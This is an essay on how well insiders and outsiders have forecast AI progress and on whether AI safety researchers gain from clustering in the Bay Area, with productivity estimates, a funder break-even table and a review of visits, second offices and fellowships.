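One insider forecast is close to being settled. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend trend lines had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. At a conference in June, a start-up founder told him that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

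*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs in a controlled contest. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the spring of 2025 but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026, far too little to rule out luck. People still took the top four individual places. A combined forecast from all 274 programs did much worse than one from the best ten, another sign that a large number of opinions does not guarantee accuracy.

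The central claim, that AI will soon take over AI research, remains open. Anthropic recently published a graph of how much of its research and development AI can do at various levels of independence. Lifland and colleagues extended the graph and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Their other simple methods give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All of these projections depend on recent trends continuing, and some of the data comes from Anthropic, one of the companies whose progress they are trying to predict.

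They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. This forecast is bold but leaves plenty of room for error. Most of the overconfidence may arise when other people repeat such a forecast without the percentages. Another panel at The Curve assumed that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027.

Outsiders disagree among themselves about AI's future. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that 350 foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything to do with AI in 2035, except that governments would fail to keep up. They may have disagreed because they don't understand the technology or because they sensibly recognise how uncertain it is. Insiders' concerns about the dangers are more widely shared than they used to be. *AI researchers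 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of human extinction. Yudkowsky's better guess about the Olympiad therefore gives little reason to trust his views on extinction.

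### Being right for poor reasons

A true belief can still rest on bad evidence. If two people in 2022 both expected an AI to win Olympiad gold by 2025, one might have plotted years of test results while the other had heard it from a housemate. Both would have been right, but the second person will go wrong as soon as the housemate does. Insiders' success so far is consistent with either kind of reasoning. The tournament's simple trend program suggests that much of that success required no secret knowledge, only a willingness to believe that a steep trend would continue. Todd says his early forecasts were too low because he half expected progress to slow to its old rate.

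After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund named after it, which gained more than 1,000% in two years. According to *Silicon Valley Has a Crisis of Confidence* (Satell, 2026), the fund crashed in July 2026 after a fairly small fall in the market, because he had borrowed heavily and his investments tended to rise and fall together. Neither the gains nor the crash proved whether he was right about AI, but the crash showed that correlated bets can cause large losses even for someone who is broadly right. A research field whose members all plan for 2027 takes a similar risk, since nobody may start the projects that need five years. If researchers on average give short timelines a 60% chance, there is still a 40% chance that the field will need those projects.

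### The case for slower change

Critics who said AI progress was about to stall have mostly lost that argument. The best alternative to the San Francisco consensus now assumes rapid progress but differs on what will follow from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani started STABL, a nonprofit that will study what slows AI's effects.

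Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. They think many AI company leaders and some of the industry's harshest critics take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles. Both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, but the leaders welcome this and the critics want to slow it down. This is a better version of the bubble critique because it identifies a particular assumption that people on both sides of San Francisco's most prominent AI debate may have stopped questioning.

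Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but companies still have to test them on patients for years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know which parts of testing could safely go faster, a question that people who expect superintelligence to cure everything have little reason to ask. They also want more work on making society resilient, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever happens with alignment.

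The economic record so far supports their view. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that, as most forecasters expected, it has not yet had large effects on national output or employment. Geography has little to do with this disagreement. Bommasani comes from Stanford, and Toner, who gives a shorter timeline than most outsiders would, works in Washington.

Their argument is weaker for AI research itself. A lab can try a new training method with computers and some staff, without patients or a regulator's approval. Research inside the labs could speed up greatly while hospitals and courts change little. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved very quickly, and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is open to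 this objection, because most of the tests behind it have clear goals and verifiable results.

Todd once expected a similar gap in mathematics, between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries, and AI crossed it within months. But a new idea for an experiment can't be checked the way a proof can. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the experiment regularly with newer models. A paper that reviewers accepted would be better evidence for the San Francisco consensus than another year of rising test scores.

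## Whether to concentrate further or spread out

If Bay Area researchers share too many assumptions, one remedy is for more of the field to work elsewhere. People who propose this may mean that the whole hub should move, that the next organisation should open in another city, or that one more researcher should not move to the Bay Area. A good argument for one of these can be irrelevant to the other two.

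A whole hub rarely moves, because each member is better off staying as long as the others do. Someone who suggested San Diego, a short flight away, as an alternative to the Bay Area conceded that the labs would not follow and that safety researchers need to work closely with them. A commenter on ES and Vaidehi's *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* thought that even someone starting from scratch would have a good reason to put AI safety organisations in the Bay Area, because more AI research probably happens there than in any other metropolitan area.

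New organisations have more freedom to choose where to locate. If a team of 15 opens in Boston, its members still work alongside their closest colleagues. Jin and colleagues found that inventors gain much more from people at their own firm than from others in the same city, so the team may lose little by being outside the Bay Area, provided it can hire in Boston.

People who relocate trade one set of colleagues for another, often for reasons that have little to do with research. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, explained in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving Britain's AI Security Institute to return to the Bay Area for family reasons. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven* suggests that people who want to move after attending a conference ask where the people they enjoyed talking to live, since many of them may also have been visitors.

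### Average and marginal gains

The average gain from a hub is how much better its members do than if they all worked apart. The marginal gain is what changes when one more person joins. Moretti's formula shows how much the two can differ, although after Wiebe's corrections it gives only a guess at the size of the effect. With an elasticity of 0.0676, the average gain in a hub of 260 people is 46%, because each member is 260^0.0676 = 1.46 times as productive as someone working alone. But a researcher who moves there from London, which has about 120 safety researchers, gains only about 5%.

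The move also affects everyone else. It raises the output of each of the 260 by about 0.026%, which adds up to 7% of one person's output. London's researchers lose a colleague, and by the same formula their combined output falls by about the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel, so the field gains little beyond the mover's own 5% gain.

Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, cite the general form of this result from urban economics. Moving activity between places raises total welfare through such spillovers only if productivity responds more strongly to size in some places than in others. Wiebe's corrected estimates suggest that it might. With his figures for the largest and smallest clusters, someone moving from a small cluster to a very large one would add 14% of a person's output to the large cluster and subtract only 2% from the small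 one. That would favour concentration, but only if safety researchers learn from the whole Bay Area technology industry rather than mainly from one another.

The next people to move may also benefit less than those who have already moved. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* criticises economic models that assume new arrivals resemble existing residents. The Bay Area attracts unusually productive people who like technology and risk, and the next 35 million arrivals would probably fit that description less well than the first 5 million. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, though on a much smaller scale. The people with the most to gain from moving to Berkeley and the least to leave behind have had years to do so, and each new arrival competes for the time of the same few mentors.

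### The case for the East Coast

In 2022 a member of the effective altruism movement proposed making the East Coast, from Boston to Washington, the movement's American centre. The author was about 70% sure of this. The proposal was mainly about where to start new organisations, programmes and events, and the author accepted that people and organisations already in the Bay Area might do best to stay, especially if they worked on AI safety. The author gave five arguments, ranked from strongest to weakest.

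The East Coast has more leading universities, where the movement finds many of its recruits. The author listed ten, including Harvard, MIT, Yale and Princeton, compared with Stanford and Berkeley in the West. One critic replied that recruiters can live near universities without everyone else doing so, and that graduates don't stay where they studied. An organiser in New York answered that students are easier to recruit if they can meet professionals who might mentor or employ them. This supports having some professionals near each university, but it doesn't show that the movement's centre needs to be there.

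The author also argued that more of the movement's causes have a base in the east: biosecurity in Boston and Baltimore, government policy in Washington, and animal welfare in New York. Critics objected that the number of people matters more than the number of causes, and that anyone who considers AI by far the most important problem has little reason to care about the other causes. Another commenter thought counting several cities as one hub was slightly like cheating, because people in a hub should be able to meet every week, and Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for that.

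Travel to Europe is easier from the East Coast. By one estimate, a flight to London takes 8 hours from New York and 11 from San Francisco, and the time difference is smaller. But San Francisco is closer to Sydney and Singapore, and the supporter of San Diego worried that moving east would weaken ties with China. Most people fly too rarely for a few hours to matter, so daily travel matters more. One New Yorker got to work in under 30 minutes by subway, but needed at least an hour to reach the same employer's San Jose office from Berkeley or San Francisco.

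The fourth argument was cost. The author thought Boston and Washington were cheaper than the Bay Area, and that someone who moved east might save $400 a month on transport alone. A critic replied that if saving money mattered so much, everyone should move to the countryside. The argument now depends on which side of the bay an organisation would otherwise choose, because a one-bedroom costs far more in San Francisco than in Boston or Washington, but not in Berkeley.

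Finally, the author argued that the movement would look less like a project of Silicon Valley billionaires if it were less tied to the Bay Area. Several readers doubted this because critics would still point to where the money comes from, and because Harvard and Oxford have their own reputation for elitism.

For AI safety, the policy part of the second argument is the most convincing, and governance researchers already act on it. The other arguments are weak reasons to move away from the labs. One reader, who was leaving California because of its cost, still thought the case for a Bay Area hub was "totally ironclad" for anyone who put AI risk first. Another disagreed, pointing out that DeepMind was mostly in London and that a ranking of the top 20 universities for AI research included only one in the Bay Area, compared with five on the East Coast and seven in China.

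A commenter also noted that the proposal conflated where the movement's hub should have been with where a founder should open now. The East Coast might have been a better hub from the start, but a founder who opens there now still gives up being near the largest group of organisations and funders. The same commenter found Boston's social life less hierarchical than the Bay Area's, but suspected that this was because its community was smaller, and that it would probably develop an inner circle too if it grew to the size of Berkeley's.

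### The case for more hubs

A 2026 proposal would leave the Bay Area as it is and open shared offices for AI safety in cities that have many technology workers but no such office. Its author suggested Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. Each office would house new organisations, independent researchers, students and remote workers, and run local events.

The main argument for spreading out is that experienced people often can't move because of their homes and families. Entering the field is already hard for them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who described it as the most complicated career change they had made. A local office would let them meet people in the field and perhaps find a job without leaving home. It would help founders in the same way, and their organisations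 would then create more local jobs.

The author also expected that offices would make remote workers more productive by giving them company and seminars, and that they would reduce groupthink. British and Bay Area researchers already have noticeably different priorities, and the author thought their debates improved both groups' work.

The author listed four arguments against the idea:

- Opening a good office takes a lot of time from capable people who could be doing something else valuable.
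- A city needs an office for its community to grow, but an office is hard to justify until there is a community to use it.
- Offices are expensive, although money is not usually what holds the field back.
- New hubs might draw people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London, and the loss could outweigh the benefit to those who can't move.

Organisers have found ways to reduce the second problem. Before leasing a building for a Boston hub, Topaz and Covarrubias asked people to register their interest (*Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, 2025). Others have started small. Horizon Omega opened a space in Montréal on 1 May with room for 8 to 10 people to work (*Ω Labs is open in Montréal*, 2026). Its first week included a potluck, a paper discussion and a community lunch. New York has Collider, a workspace for AI safety and other social causes.

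Mox, a San Francisco office with 183 members, set out to raise $450,000 for 2026 on top of its earnings. If an office elsewhere needed the same subsidy and brought in three experienced people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the subsidy would come to $150,000 per person. The money would be much harder to justify if the office only gave existing researchers a nicer place to work.

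The fourth objection also depends on who uses the office. Suppose Moretti's formula is right and a new hub has 30 researchers. Someone who leaves the Bay Area's 260 to join them becomes about 14% less productive, while a recruit who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety adds a whole researcher's output. One such recruit would make up for the output lost when about six people move from the Bay Area, or more than six if the formula overstates the benefit of large clusters. New hubs could still do harm if the people who left were the few mentors on whom many newcomers depend.

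### A break-even test for funders

A funder can work out how much the Bay Area would have to raise a researcher's productivity to justify the extra cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher costs $150,000 a year in the Bay Area and $115,000 elsewhere. METR pays far more than either.

A budget of $3.45 million pays for 23 researchers in the Bay Area or 30 elsewhere. If money is scarce and good candidates are plentiful, working in the Bay Area must make each researcher about 30% more productive (30 ÷ 23 ≈ 1.30) for the 23 to produce as much as the 30.

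If people are scarce, the money saved can't hire anyone else. Suppose the funder has found only ten suitable people. Putting them all in the Bay Area costs $350,000 more, or $35,000 each, and is worthwhile if the extra work is worth more than that. The required gain is

extra cost per researcher ÷ value of a researcher's yearly output elsewhere

| Value of a year's work to the funder | Gain needed to justify the Bay Area |
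|---|---|
| $115,000 (no more than it costs) | 30% |
| $250,000 | 14% |
| $500,000 | 7% |
| $1,000,000 | 3.5% |

The estimated gain for an established researcher who moves from London is 0–5%, well below the 30% needed to justify the move when money is scarce. A funder in that position should support the researcher in London. Even if a year's work is worth $500,000, the gain is slightly too small to justify the move unless it brings some other benefit, such as access to a lab. For someone in a city with only 13 safety researchers, Moretti's formula gives a gain of 22%, which is still too small when money is scarce but easily large enough when researchers are scarce.

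However, a shortage of researchers is also a reason not to insist that they move. If two out of ten refuse, the other eight must each become 25% more productive to match what all ten would have done elsewhere. If half refuse, the rest must each double their output. A funder who values researchers highly should therefore be willing to pay for a move, but should rarely make it a condition of the grant.

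In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts on hiring in the field and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. But organisations struggle to find heads of operations, grantmakers (there are only 30 to 60 worldwide), and senior researchers who can supervise the fellows. Much of this information comes from a few organisations, particularly MATS and Coefficient Giving, so it may not describe the whole field. If it is roughly right, the people the field is short of find it harder to relocate than the young researchers it has plenty of.

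Junior researchers still need supervision, so a funder should ask where a good mentor has time to supervise them, whether in Berkeley or elsewhere.

### Which work needs to be in the Bay Area?

The test does not distinguish between kinds of research, but some kinds gain much more than others from being in the Bay Area. Nobody has measured the gain for each kind, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence about lab access, clusters and hiring.

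| Kind of work | Gain from the Bay Area | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment inside OpenAI or Anthropic | High during the assignment | Evaluators must spend time in the lab's office to use its internal systems |
| Training as a new researcher | High for a few months | Many mentors and future employers are there |
| Tests of unreleased models over the internet | Low to moderate | Researchers need the lab's permission more than a nearby address |
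| Experiments on open-weight models | Low to moderate | Anyone can download the models and rent computers, but local engineers can help |
| Theory | Low for established researchers | A few good collaborators matter more than labs or equipment |
| Government policy | Usually low | Officials and legislators are in other cities |

The case for working in the Bay Area is clearest for assessments that must be done inside a lab there, but evaluators can go home when the assignment ends.

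With open-weight models, help from nearby engineers is worth most to someone who is new to the work or has no experienced colleagues.

Theorists rarely need that kind of help, and some prefer quiet. MIRI looked for a campus close to nature when it considered leaving Berkeley. A theorist has good reason to live near their best collaborators, whether those collaborators are in Berkeley or Prague.

People who work on policy often need to live outside the Bay Area. Żurek writes that those who work on American policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and that those who work on European policy will probably need to be in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance. The exceptions are people who write policies inside a lab or need to know in detail how labs work. Even they might do better to spend a few months in San Francisco and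 then take what they have learned to Washington.

### Visits, second offices and fellowships

A long visit may give newcomers much of what they want from the Bay Area. Żurek, who came from organising an effective altruism group, spent six months there on Constellation's Astra Fellowship, in its track for people who build the field by running programmes and advising newcomers. The fellowship provided a mentor, useful contacts and the chance to learn full-time, and Żurek could not imagine entering that kind of work from outside the field without something similar. An enthusiastic summer visitor to Berkeley guessed that talking to people who had been there would give less than half the benefit of going. A year later, the visitor thought London, Oxford and Cambridge were good alternatives in many ways.

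For someone who already has a job elsewhere, visits can be much cheaper than moving. Two three-week trips a year at $6,000 each would cost $12,000, about a third of the $35,000 difference in the break-even test. The trips would be the better choice if they gave more than a third of the benefit of living in the Bay Area. They might well, because the labs Catalini studied in Paris kept working together after they moved apart. Visits are less useful for chance conversations, and a visitor with no introductions or desk may spend most of three weeks trying to arrange meetings.

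Researchers at a second office can pass knowledge to colleagues who never visit it. About 81% of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other clusters. Giroud and colleagues compared sites in the same city, field and year whose parent firms had inventors in different places. Inventors at a site produced more patents when the clusters around their firm's other sites grew. Moving from the lower to the upper quarter of sites, ranked by the size of these connected clusters, was associated with 8.2% more patents per inventor.

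The benefit did not shrink with distance. It remained when the economists left out connected clusters within 500 miles, which fits the idea that colleagues share what they learn by email and video calls. Firms gained nothing from a site in the large cluster unless inventors worked at that site. Giroud and colleagues compare these inventors to antennas that pick up local knowledge and pass it on. A firm's sites elsewhere became more productive even if they had no inventors, though only about half as much as sites with inventors.

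By this reasoning, a London organisation that wants to learn from the Bay Area should send two or three researchers there rather than a fundraiser or office manager, who would not learn the same things. The study extends Moretti's research design, so Wiebe's criticisms are a reason for caution, but it compares sites within the same city, which avoids some of the problems with comparing cities. It also estimates that doubling the size of the connected clusters raises output per inventor by only about 1.5%, so a second office that costs much more per researcher than that gain is worth needs another justification, such as hiring or access to a lab.

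Organisations can also keep their main office in the Bay Area and let some staff work from a hub elsewhere. Trajectory Labs, a Toronto office that opened in January 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy, gives over 30 people free desks and two shared lunches a week. Most of its full-time safety researchers are independent or work remotely for nonprofits. When it announced its opening, its members included a research resident at Berkeley's FAR.AI and a researcher at Epoch AI, who could both stay in Toronto without their employers having to open an office there.

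Rotating fellowships bring new people to a hub every few months, and fellows are free to go home afterwards. More results have been reported for these fellowships than for visits or second offices, but the results don't show how much the location contributed. In one MATS survey, 78% of former fellows who responded thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme, which included a mentor, a stipend and a computing budget as well as time in the city. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part.

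MATS could test fairly cheaply how much being in Berkeley helps its fellows, because it also runs in London. It could find fellows willing to go to either city whose mentors could supervise them remotely, assign each to a city at random, and ask reviewers who didn't know the locations to judge their work. MATS would also have to follow the fellows for at least a year or two, since a contact made in Berkeley might not lead to a job or a joint paper until long after the fellowship.
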